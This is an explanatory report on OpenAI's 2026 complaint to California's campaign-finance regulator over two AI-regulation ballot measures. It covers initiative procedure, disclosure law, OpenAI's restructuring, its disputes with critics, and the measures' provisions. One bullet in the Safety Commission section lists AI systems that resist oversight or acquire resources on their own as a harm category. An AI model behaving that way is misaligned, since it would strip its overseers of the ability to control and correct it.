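# OpenAI's 2026 Complaint Against Two California Ballot Measures to Regulate AI Companies

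## How California ballot initiatives work and who must disclose their backers

In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California's campaign-finance regulator to investigate Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience who had filed two ballot measures to regulate AI companies. Oldham dropped both within days and blamed pressure from OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's filing was an administrative complaint, not a lawsuit, although some headlines used the word "sues".

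One of the measures would have put large developers of advanced AI under a new state commission. The other would have done the same to AI companies organized as public benefit corporations or nonprofits. California's rules on putting proposals before voters and on disclosing who pays for the effort governed what Oldham could do with the measures. A proponent needs little money to start an initiative but a great deal to finish one, and the duty to disclose begins at some point between those stages.

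### From filing to the ballot

California adopted the initiative process at a special election in October 1911, after Governor Hiram Johnson promised citizens a way to make law without the governor or the Legislature. An initiative statute is a proposed state law that citizens put to a public vote by gathering signatures, and it passes with a simple majority. Legislators can amend a voter-approved statute only with voters' approval, unless the initiative allows otherwise. A company that dislikes an initiative therefore has more reason to stop it early than it would with an ordinary bill.

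The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) sets out the steps, though its signature totals are now out of date. The people who formally submit an initiative are called its proponents. They may write the text themselves or hire a lawyer. They then send the text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, public contact details and a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that they are adult US citizens living in California. The state refunds the fee if the initiative qualifies for the ballot within two years of receiving its official summary.

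The Attorney General then posts the text for 30 days of public comment. The proponent may amend it during that time and for five days afterward, as long as the changes are "reasonably germane" to the original subject. The Legislative Analyst, who advises the Legislature on fiscal matters, and the Department of Finance have 50 days from filing to estimate what the proposal would cost or save state and local government. After receiving the estimate, the Attorney General has 15 days to issue the title and summary, the official description that must appear on every petition page where voters sign. Together the two limits allow 65 days. According to the timeline in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, Oldham filed on December 1, 2025, and the state cleared him to collect signatures 65 days later, on February 4, 2026.

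Nobody may circulate a petition before that clearance, after which the proponent has 180 days to collect and submit signatures. The California Secretary of State's notice, *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), gave Oldham until August 3, 2026 to give county officials the signatures of 546,651 registered voters, equal to 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in 2022. The Secretary of State set the same total and deadline for the other measure. A proponent who collects a quarter of the signatures, about 136,700, must report it to the state, and both houses of the Legislature must then hold public hearings. The Legislature cannot change the initiative or keep it off the ballot.

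The August deadline was too late for the November 2026 ballot. The Secretary of State must certify an initiative at least 131 days before the general election, which meant by June 25, 39 days before Oldham's petitions were due. County officials also had to finish checking the signatures by then, usually by random sample but sometimes one by one. The state therefore suggested submitting petitions much earlier, by January 12 for a full check or April 17 for a sample, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. The January date had passed three weeks before Oldham could lawfully collect signatures, and the April date left 72 days, which would have required about 7,600 valid signatures a day.

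California votes on initiatives only at the November general election in even-numbered years or at a special election, so a proponent who took the full 180 days would in effect have been aiming for November 2028. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 26-0001* (2026) describes this restriction in summarizing a proposal to lift it.

A proponent may withdraw an initiative until it qualifies, and each petition must carry a notice telling voters this. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) describes this as an "offramp" that the Legislature created about a decade earlier so that proponents could trade an initiative for a compromise bill, though a proponent may withdraw for any reason. Oldham was the only proponent of both measures, so his decision alone was enough to end them.

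### Cost and odds

Initiative campaigns spend most of their first-stage money on signatures. In 2024, California campaigns spent an average of $15.08 per required signature, by Ballotpedia's count. At that rate, 546,651 signatures cost about $8.2 million. Campaigns collect more signatures than required because many are invalid. Ballotpedia reports that another 2026 campaign submitted more than 918,000, of which county officials found 78.7 percent valid on average. With the same share of valid signatures, Oldham would have needed about 695,000 for each measure. The $8.2 million estimate already covers the extra signatures, because the average is based on the number required, not the number collected. It does not account for a rushed schedule or for the many other petitions competing for signature gatherers in 2026, which led Klaus and colleagues to expect a "hefty price".

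Few proposed California ballot initiatives become law. Proponents had submitted 2,152 by December 2025, and 19 percent gathered enough signatures. Of the 401 that reached the ballot, 35 percent passed, which is roughly 140 new laws, or about one for every fifteen filings. These figures include both wealthy campaigns and hopeless ones, so a filer without money presumably faces worse odds.

A filing is therefore weak evidence of a funded campaign. One person with $2,000 and a draft can get an official title and summary. Getting the measure onto the ballot after that costs millions of dollars, and any backers would normally have to identify themselves at that stage.

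### What the Political Reform Act requires

In 1974, California voters passed the Political Reform Act, which created the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the five-member agency that enforces it. The FPPC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) explains that the Act covers campaign money, lobbying, conflicts of interest and government ethics. The Act regulates ballot-measure campaigns mainly by requiring disclosure, but it also bans some contributions and spending. Since January 1, 2026, foreign nationals other than lawful permanent residents and people with DACA protection may not contribute to or spend on these campaigns, according to the FPPC's *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act* (2026).

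Disclosure duties attach to a "committee", a word that in this law can mean a single person. Justia's *Government Code Section 82013* (2025) reproduces the definition. A person or group becomes a committee by doing any of these things in a calendar year:

- receiving contributions of $2,000 or more;
- making independent expenditures (spending that supports or opposes a candidate or measure without coordination with the campaign) of $1,000 or more;
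- giving $10,000 or more to candidates or committees, or at their request.

Under Justia's *Government Code Section 82015* (2023), contributions include not only cash but also forgiven loans, enforceable promises to pay, and wages that one person pays so that another can work for a committee. If a company pays a consultant to help a campaign, for example, the campaign must count the payment as a contribution. The definition excludes volunteer work and payments that clearly have no political purpose.

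Whether a group must file campaign reports depends on timing as well as the amount of money involved. The statute defines a "measure" to include any proposition that someone intends to put to the voters, but the FPPC's *What is a California Ballot Measure Committee?* (2020), a chapter of its campaign manual, treats an initiative as a measure only once its proponents begin to circulate petitions. In one of the manual's examples, a group raises $20,000 while an initiative is still in draft and owes no public report until the first petition goes out. The same rule applies to supporters and opponents. So if a proponent withdraws an initiative before circulating petitions, the ordinary campaign reports never come due, however much money was raised or spent.

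Once circulation starts, a committee has ten days to register with the Secretary of State and name its treasurer and principal officers. It must also name the proponent if he or she has significant influence over its decisions. Its reports must identify earlier donors who knew, or had reason to know, that their money would go toward the measure, and may have to include early spending on filing fees and on legal work to secure a place on the ballot. The cost of drafting the text is normally exempt, so even a campaign that goes ahead may never have to reveal who paid the lawyer who wrote its initiative, if the lawyer did nothing beyond drafting it.

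Committees must disclose large contributions sooner. A committee formed for a state measure must report each contribution of $5,000 or more within ten days. During the last 90 days before the election, it must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. An organization that supplies at least 80 percent of a committee's money counts as its sponsor, and the committee must include the sponsor's name in its own.

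California's disclosure rules are more lenient for nonprofits that also do other work, which matters in disputes over hidden donors. According to the same manual, such a group may have to disclose the donors behind its ballot-measure spending if it spends more than $50,000 in twelve months or more than $100,000 over four calendar years, or if it raises money specifically for a measure. Below those amounts, a group that has not asked for money for a measure can often spend from its general funds without naming its donors.

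#### Whether the filing fee counts

Oldham's two filings each carried a $2,000 fee, and anyone who receives $2,000 in contributions becomes a committee. If someone else had paid either fee, the payment would look like a contribution large enough to reach that threshold. A proponent's own money is harder to classify. The Act counts candidates' personal money as a contribution to their own campaigns, except what they pay in filing fees. Section 84101, in Legalfina's *Section § 84100*, makes a similar exception when candidates calculate whether they have reached $2,000. Neither provision mentions initiative proponents.

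The filing fee does not appear to count toward the threshold, because the threshold concerns contributions a person receives, and someone who pays the fee out of pocket has not received any. One could argue that the fee counts because the exception covers only candidates, but that reading fits the wording less well. The FPPC's manual does not settle the point. It lists filing fees among the early expenses that an existing committee may have to report, but that does not determine whether paying one creates a committee. Under either reading, the manual's account of timing implies that no report would be due before circulation.

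#### Lobbying

Lobbying rules apply to attempts to influence legislators and state agencies, whereas campaign rules apply to attempts to influence voters. Lobbying firms and those who employ lobbyists must register with the Secretary of State. According to a bill digest on LegiPlex (2019), the FPPC extends the employers' filing duties to coalitions of ten or more persons who share the cost of influencing legislative or administrative action. A group that spends money to press for a bill in Sacramento can owe lobbying reports even if it has no ballot initiative, and filing an initiative does not by itself count as lobbying.

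OpenAI has filed complaints under both parts of the Act. Its 2025 complaint accused the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), a group with undisclosed donors, of breaking lobbying law while supporting a bill that could have hindered OpenAI's restructuring, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. Evidence that a group lobbied without reporting it would not show that it secretly funded an initiative, or vice versa.

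### How the FPPC handles a sworn complaint

Anyone can file a complaint with the FPPC, and can make it a sworn complaint by signing under penalty of perjury. The complainant must identify who broke the Act, if known, and which provision they broke, and must supply facts and evidence or explain where investigators could find them. The FPPC's *File a Complaint* warns against relying solely on AI, after the agency rejected several complaints based on incorrect AI analysis. The FPPC has no jurisdiction over misleading campaign materials or violations of the Elections Code.

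The FPPC regulation *Complaints Filed with the Commission* lists the procedural rights that come with a sworn complaint. The Enforcement Division normally sends a copy of the complaint within three business days to each person accused, who may respond. Within 14 days, it tells the complainant whether it intends to open a case, refer the matter to another agency, take no action, or take more time. The complainant then has 20 days to ask the FPPC's executive director to reconsider.

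Under *Government Code section 83115*, as published by Public.Law, the commission "shall investigate" possible violations when it receives a sworn complaint. In practice, staff first check whether the complaint offers enough evidence of a violation and whether the Act covers the conduct. That review usually takes a few days to a few weeks, according to the FPPC's *Media FAQs*. A newly filed complaint therefore contains only the complainant's allegations and does not indicate the agency's view of them.

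Two days after emailing notice to the accused, the FPPC may release a complaint to anyone who asks, but its staff may not comment on the specific facts while the matter is pending. Someone accused of hiding donors can therefore face press questions within a week, before the FPPC has made any finding.

According to the FPPC's *Enforcement* page, staff close a case with a no-action letter if the evidence is insufficient or disproves the allegation, an advisory letter if the person seems to need information about the law, and a warning letter if there was a violation but little public harm. For more serious violations, they can seek fines of up to $5,000 per violation, which the commissioners must approve. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, and the Act allows civil suits, but the agency resolves the vast majority of cases administratively. In *No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2025-00766;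 John Maceri*, for example, Evans (2026), an FPPC attorney, closed a case involving a sworn complaint because the evidence did not support a finding that anyone had violated the Act.

FPPC fines are small for a company or committee with millions to spend on a statewide campaign. In 2025 the FPPC resolved 1,268 cases and imposed $543,539 in fines, an average of about $430 per case. A fine of $5,000 per violation, plus the cost of a lawyer, could worry a private individual much more.

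### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company legally organized to pursue a stated public benefit alongside profit. It sells stock to shareholders and may pay them dividends. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the stated benefit, but the law gives them wide discretion over how. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce that duty.

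A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it. If it is a charity, its assets are committed to its charitable purpose, and the state Attorney General can sue to enforce that commitment. When a nonprofit moves assets into a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as the one that has held OpenAI's business since 2025, investors can gain part ownership of assets that had been committed entirely to a charitable purpose.

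The names are easy to confuse in California, where corporate law calls an ordinary charity a "nonprofit public benefit corporation" and the state's for-profit version a "benefit corporation". Delaware calls its for-profit version a "public benefit corporation".

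## OpenAI's restructuring and the campaign against it, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and left the nonprofit's board in charge. OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

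### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new Delaware public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer direct it. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that some of SoftBank's planned funding depended on the restructuring.

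Because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, two state officials could challenge the plan. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the idea first came out. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also investigated, because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

The plan's opponents had little in common beyond opposing it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, sued in the summer of 2024 and asked the court to block the conversion. That December, Meta, another competitor, urged Bonta to stop the conversion. According to The Markup (2025), Meta argued that other startups would copy OpenAI and enjoy a nonprofit's tax advantages until they made money. The consumer group Public Citizen had been asking both states to investigate since Altman's firing. Former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates joined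 the appeals in April 2025.

The broadest opposition came from California charities. In January 2025, 27 foundations and nonprofit groups sent Bonta a letter, published as the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argued that all of OpenAI's assets were committed to charity, and that moving the business into a Delaware public benefit corporation would release them from that purpose, because the directors of such a company must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

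The letter's main precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993. Under pressure from the state, it funded two new foundations with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. The coalition wanted Bonta to block OpenAI's restructuring until an independent valuation had established what the charity was owed and until its governance was free of profit-seeking.

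In April the coalition followed up with a 29-page complaint, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which more than 50 organizations supported. The coalition later campaigned under the name EyesOnOpenAI. OpenAI answered Bonta in May with its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the coalition of "serious misconceptions" and likening its arguments to those of OpenAI's competitors.

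Bonta kept his investigation separate from Musk's lawsuit. His office declined to join the lawsuit in April 2025 because it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

OpenAI changed course in early May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new company. Delaware attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The change addressed the coalition's complaint that the nonprofit would become a mere shareholder, but the coalition remained opposed. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said in a statement collected in the foundation's *News Round-Up* that the nonprofit still lacked independence from profit-seeking.

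### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

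Whether this price was fair depends on how much of OpenAI one counts as charitable property. Shortly before the deal, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, EyesOnOpenAI valued the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, more than twice the value of the stake. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction. California accepted the transaction on the condition that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither state's published document gives the size of the stake.

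A 26 percent shareholder would not normally control a company. The foundation's control comes from special shares, called Class N stock, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation must also approve any change to the company's stated mission and any sale of its material assets. The other main conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

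- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the chair of that committee, must have no seat on the company's board.
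- The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge.
- The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

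The first condition is an exception to the usual balancing of mission against profit, which still applies to other business decisions, such as pricing. The notice requirement gives California limited power. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study a proposed change, but the agreement gives it no express right to refuse one. The agreement also lets the foundation's board decide whether to ever give up the Class N shares. Bonta reserved his existing legal powers, so he could still go to court.

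Bonta said he had won concessions that would keep charitable assets in charitable use, make safety a priority and keep OpenAI in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

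Much of the later criticism concerned the overlap between the two boards. At first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company it was supposed to supervise. The foundation added a second director who wasn't on the company's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

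Musk's lawsuit reached trial in spring 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked both attorneys general to investigate what it called his "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in trying to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). In May a jury rejected the suit because Musk had waited too long to file it, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

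Evidence from the trial nevertheless gave EyesOnOpenAI new material. That month it asked Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details of a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). The coalition also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board, according to an Economic Security Project press release. In July, as OpenAI moved toward selling shares to the public, two of the coalition's members took their case to the federal securities regulator in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

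### CANI and the bill to stop the conversion

The foundations behind EyesOnOpenAI signed their letters and were well known in California, but the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) was new, and outsiders could not tell who was funding it. CANI sponsored Assembly Bill 501, which Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced in February 2025. As first written, the bill would have complicated OpenAI's conversion and might have halted it. In March, Papan abruptly rewrote the bill and said she needed more time, which removed the immediate threat to the conversion.

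OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, then wrote to CANI to ask who funded it and whether it was working with Musk. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) describes the letter. O'Leary said she was asking because several of CANI's public positions "echo themes and language" from Musk's efforts to stop the restructuring. She also asked to meet with the group and its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner.

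CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied that Musk funded the group and called it a grassroots organization. She named two funders: Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in November 2024. She also listed prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as supporters, but did not say they had given money. CANI had incorporated too recently to have filed tax documents disclosing its finances.

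Warren's answer did not settle the matter because she named some funders without giving amounts or a full list. CANI also had help from a prominent political law firm, which is unusual for a small grassroots group. OpenAI later claimed that the group's named leader was a front. If so, knowing who ran CANI on paper would not reveal who made its decisions.

The evidence of a link to Musk was thin. People who object to the same transaction under the same charity law are likely to make similar arguments, and the foundations' coalition made many of the same points. The one known point of contact concerned Balaji's death. Musk had publicly questioned the police finding of suicide, and Balaji's family had appealed to him to investigate further. This shared interest doesn't show who paid for CANI's work. Politico found no definite sign of a connection beyond OpenAI's suggestions.

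CANI's secrecy was not in itself illegal, because California does not require a nonprofit to publish its donors merely for taking a position on a bill. But the state's lobbying rules can require a group to report its spending, and OpenAI based its next move on those rules.

### OpenAI's first complaint to the FPPC

In July 2025 OpenAI filed a complaint against CANI with the FPPC. O'Leary wrote that CANI had "committed multiple violations" of the Political Reform Act and asked the agency to investigate immediately. According to a 2025 report by the radio station NewsTalk 98.7, the complaint accused CANI of breaking lobbying rules while it supported Papan's bill and of having hidden ties to Musk.

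The FPPC could act on only part of this. Failing to register or to report lobbying expenses can violate the Act. CANI could share Musk's aims and take his money without violating it, unless the law required CANI to report the payments. The suspected tie to Musk explained why OpenAI cared about CANI's finances, but OpenAI still needed evidence of unreported lobbying.

The FPPC dismissed the complaint that autumn for lack of evidence. OpenAI had already tried at least twice to learn more from CANI directly. The dismissal did not establish who had funded CANI or show that OpenAI's suspicions were false.

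After the dismissal, OpenAI's lawyer met with FPPC staff. This shows that OpenAI was still interested in the agency, though such a meeting does not reopen a case. CANI appeared again in OpenAI's February 2026 complaint.

### The subpoenas to critics

Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another way to look for funding from him, because a party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena outsiders for relevant documents. OpenAI had tried this with CANI before going to the FPPC, asking about the group's funding and any connection to Musk.

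In October 2025, NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. They included CANI; the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the charities' campaign; Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies; and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI and received a large donation from Musk in 2015.

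The recipients objected mainly to the breadth of the requests. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Calvin said that he had sent OpenAI a written objection instead of the messages and that OpenAI never replied. He also said that Musk did not fund Encode.

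Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he would gladly have answered a question about whether Musk funded him. He said OpenAI instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had campaigned against the restructuring and whether any had coordinated with Musk.

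Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode about its donors and its contacts with Musk. It less clearly justifies asking for Calvin's correspondence with legislators about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. It also fits the Midas Project less well, because Kwon objected to that group's campaigning, not to a court filing. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer a broad subpoena. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation.

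### The Charitable Trust measure

On December 1, 2025, five weeks after the restructuring closed, Suchir Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, filed initiative 25-0032, the Charitable Trust measure. CANI openly sponsored her campaign. Oldham filed his two measures the same day. According to Ballotpedia, Ramarao told Politico that her measure was a response to OpenAI's restructuring.

The proposal changed substantially in its first five weeks. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* summarizes the original. Ramarao (2026) submitted the replacement, *California Charitable Assets Protection Act*, on January 5.

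| | First text (December 1, 2025) | Amended text (January 5, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Charitable Research Oversight Board, inside the state Department of Justice | Charitable Trust Oversight Board, an independent state agency |
| Who is covered | Research nonprofits with a public-benefit mission and over $1 billion in assets | Research charities that convert or transfer substantial assets to a for-profit company, and the companies that receive them |
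| Board members | Seven to nine, including a Nobel laureate, two professors and three authors of proposals on how covered organizations should fulfill their missions | Seven, appointed by five statewide elected officials, mainly from a list of vetted experts |
| Former employees of covered organizations | Up to two seats | Barred for five years after leaving |
| Conversions already completed | The board could reverse any since January 1, 2024 | The organizations would have to keep their promises to the state or face penalties |

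The last change mattered most to OpenAI. The original text would have allowed the board to undo the October 2025 restructuring. The official summary of the amended text, the California Department of Justice's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), does not mention this power. The amended text would have let OpenAI keep its structure under much tighter supervision.

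The amended text covers OpenAI without relying on its name, because it defines a "conversion" to include any arrangement in which a nonprofit keeps control rights over a public benefit corporation. It also gives legal force to any memorandum of understanding with the Attorney General connected to a conversion, and OpenAI had signed one in October. Changing the terms would have required the consent of the new board, the state Department of Justice and a court.

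Several provisions addressed critics' complaints about the October deal. The measure treated a nonprofit's control over a company as a charitable asset in its own right, so the OpenAI Foundation would have needed a court's approval to give up its Class N shares. It also required the nonprofit to appoint independent directors. Anyone who had sat on the company's board in the previous three years would not count as independent, and nearly all of the foundation's directors at the time of the deal would have failed that test.

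The board would have had authority over much more than corporate structure. It could have held hearings, investigated, imposed penalties and decided what an organization's promises to benefit the public required in practice. Companies developing advanced AI would have needed its approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities.

For organizations that had promised to benefit "humanity" or "the public", the text defined "safety and security" to include the fair distribution of economic gains, the protection of democratic institutions and environmental sustainability. A seven-member board with that mandate could have found grounds to object to almost any major decision, and a company would have had trouble predicting which decisions the board would oppose. Supporters could reply that a mission as broad as OpenAI's needs an equally broad test.

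The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) lists penalties of up to $20 million in civil fines for evading the rules and up to a year in jail for deliberately disobeying them. If the state was not already pursuing a case, members of the public could sue and keep 25 to 50 percent of the money awarded.

An organization that broke its conversion agreement would have faced "charitable asset recapture", a payment at least equal to the fair market value of all its assets. The money could go only to charitable work consistent with the original nonprofit's mission. A breach of the October memorandum could therefore have cost OpenAI the value of its entire business.

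The Legislative Analyst expected the system to cost the state from millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly over $100 million, with fees and penalties covering most of the cost. The Analyst also found it unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision. If voters had approved the measure, it would probably have faced a court challenge before the board could use its strongest powers.

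#### What happened to the measure

The state cleared both Ramarao and Oldham to collect signatures on February 4, 2026, with the same signature requirement and August 3 deadline. Ramarao did not withdraw her measure, and it stayed in circulation until the deadline.

On August 14 the Secretary of State's office declared that the petition had failed to qualify for the ballot because the signatures filed with county officials across California fell short of the required number (Hackeling, 2026, *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets*). The notice gives no total, so the campaign may not have submitted any.

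Ramarao probably collected fewer than about 136,700 signatures, a quarter of the number required. The California Secretary of State's list of failed measures notes that another measure reached a quarter of its requirement, but it has no such note for hers. CANI's backing, whoever paid for it, does not appear to have produced the multimillion-dollar signature drive that a statewide initiative normally requires.

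## The measure to create an AI Safety Commission

On December 1, 2025, the day Ramarao filed the Charitable Trust measure, Oldham filed the Safety Commission measure, initiative 25-0034. Like her, he replaced his first text on January 5, 2026. The 28-page replacement, *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), proposed a seven-member state commission to oversee the largest developers of advanced AI. If a developer's safeguards fell behind a competitor's, the commission could make that developer wait up to 180 days before training or releasing a more capable system. The measure applied to companies of any legal form, whereas Oldham's Public Benefit measure covered only public benefit corporations and nonprofits.

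### Making developers pay for harm

Oldham's argument started from what economists call an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. In his account, AI companies collect the profits from automation while workers lose income and taxpayers pay for the social services those workers then need. He compared this to pollution and wanted developers to prevent the harm, reduce it or pay for it. The measure listed five categories:

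- **Workforce displacement:** lost income, lost benefits and the cost of finding new work for people whose jobs AI takes over.
- **Safety risks:** physical injury, damage to critical infrastructure, biological threats and cybersecurity breaches.
- **Loss of human control:** AI systems that resist oversight or acquire resources and abilities on their own.
- **Democratic integrity:** manipulation of elections, public debate or government decisions.
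- **Concentration of power:** economic, informational or political power so concentrated that it undermines competition and accountability.

The comparison with pollution works better for some of these harms than for others. If an AI system helps someone sabotage a power grid, the victims are identifiable and a court can estimate what they lost. Job losses are harder to compare to pollution. Economists usually distinguish pollution from losses caused by competition, because when a cheaper method replaces a worker, part of the lost wage becomes someone else's savings. There is also no agreed way to price an excessive concentration of power. For that category, the measure required companies to "maintain distributed governance" and left the commission to define the phrase.

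The first text seems to have required more of companies than its replacement. Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* in December 2025 that Oldham's measures would require that workers share in AI companies' benefits. Ballotpedia likewise said one aim of the first text was for displaced workers and the public to benefit from AI. The replacement disclaimed any "extraction of benefits" and barred the commission from imposing obligations except to address harm from a company's own systems, so it could not have imposed them on a developer merely for being profitable.

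### Which companies it covered

A company came under the measure only if it passed three tests. It had to do substantial research on advanced AI in California, either by basing its main research operation there or by employing at least 100 people in the state who worked mainly on advanced AI. It also had to meet at least two of six criteria for size:

- a market value above $10 billion, with AI accounting for a substantial part of the value or operations;
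- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from products or services that use AI;
- training of AI systems with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI research, development, safety or deployment.

Many large technology companies could meet two of these without building advanced AI, so the remaining test mattered most. The company had to develop or control AI systems capable enough to pose a material risk of the five harms. The commission would set that threshold by regulation, publish the tests it relied on and update them at least once a year. Until it did, a system would cross the threshold by meeting any one of three interim criteria:

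- its training used more than 10^26 operations;
- it achieved passing scores on professional exams in at least three of five fields: law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis;
- it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention.

The interim criteria would expire 150 days after the commission began work, except for companies that had already registered under them. Those companies would stay covered until 60 days after the commission published its own definition. If the commission took longer than 150 days to publish it, new developers would be unregulated in the meantime, while established ones would remain covered.

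Oldham's measure would probably have covered few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53, California's existing law on advanced AI, covers about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SB 53 also uses the 10^26 figure, but it has no test for research in California. Oldham's measure would have imposed no duties on a developer without a substantial research operation in the state, even if it had millions of users there.

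#### Openly released systems

An AI system's weights are the numerical values it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system. The measure exempted a system once its developer had published the weights under a license allowing unrestricted use, modification and redistribution, so a license that prohibited certain uses would not have qualified. The exemption follows because the measure tied duties to control over a system, and a developer cannot monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers.

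The measure classified publishing a system's weights as a "capability expansion", its term for an increase in a system's abilities, reach or autonomy large enough to trigger state review. The developer would have had to assess the risks and notify the state before publishing. Because nobody can recall published weights, that notice period would have been the commission's last real chance to prevent harm from the system.

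### Registration and certification

The measure would have taken effect the day after voters approved it, with 180 days to get the commission running. In the meantime, the Attorney General would register companies and collect their fees. The Governor would appoint three commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and the Attorney General two. The Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly Speaker would appoint one each. No one who had held a senior job at a covered company in the previous three years could serve as a commissioner, and commissioners could not work at a covered company for five years after leaving office.

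A company already covered when the measure took effect would have 90 days to register, and one covered later would have at least 60. The company would describe its ownership and structure, senior people, AI systems and safety practices, and could continue its existing business while registering. It would also submit a Protection Plan explaining how it would prevent, reduce or compensate for each of the five kinds of harm. The plan would be public, apart from trade secrets, and the company would have to update it every year and before every capability expansion.

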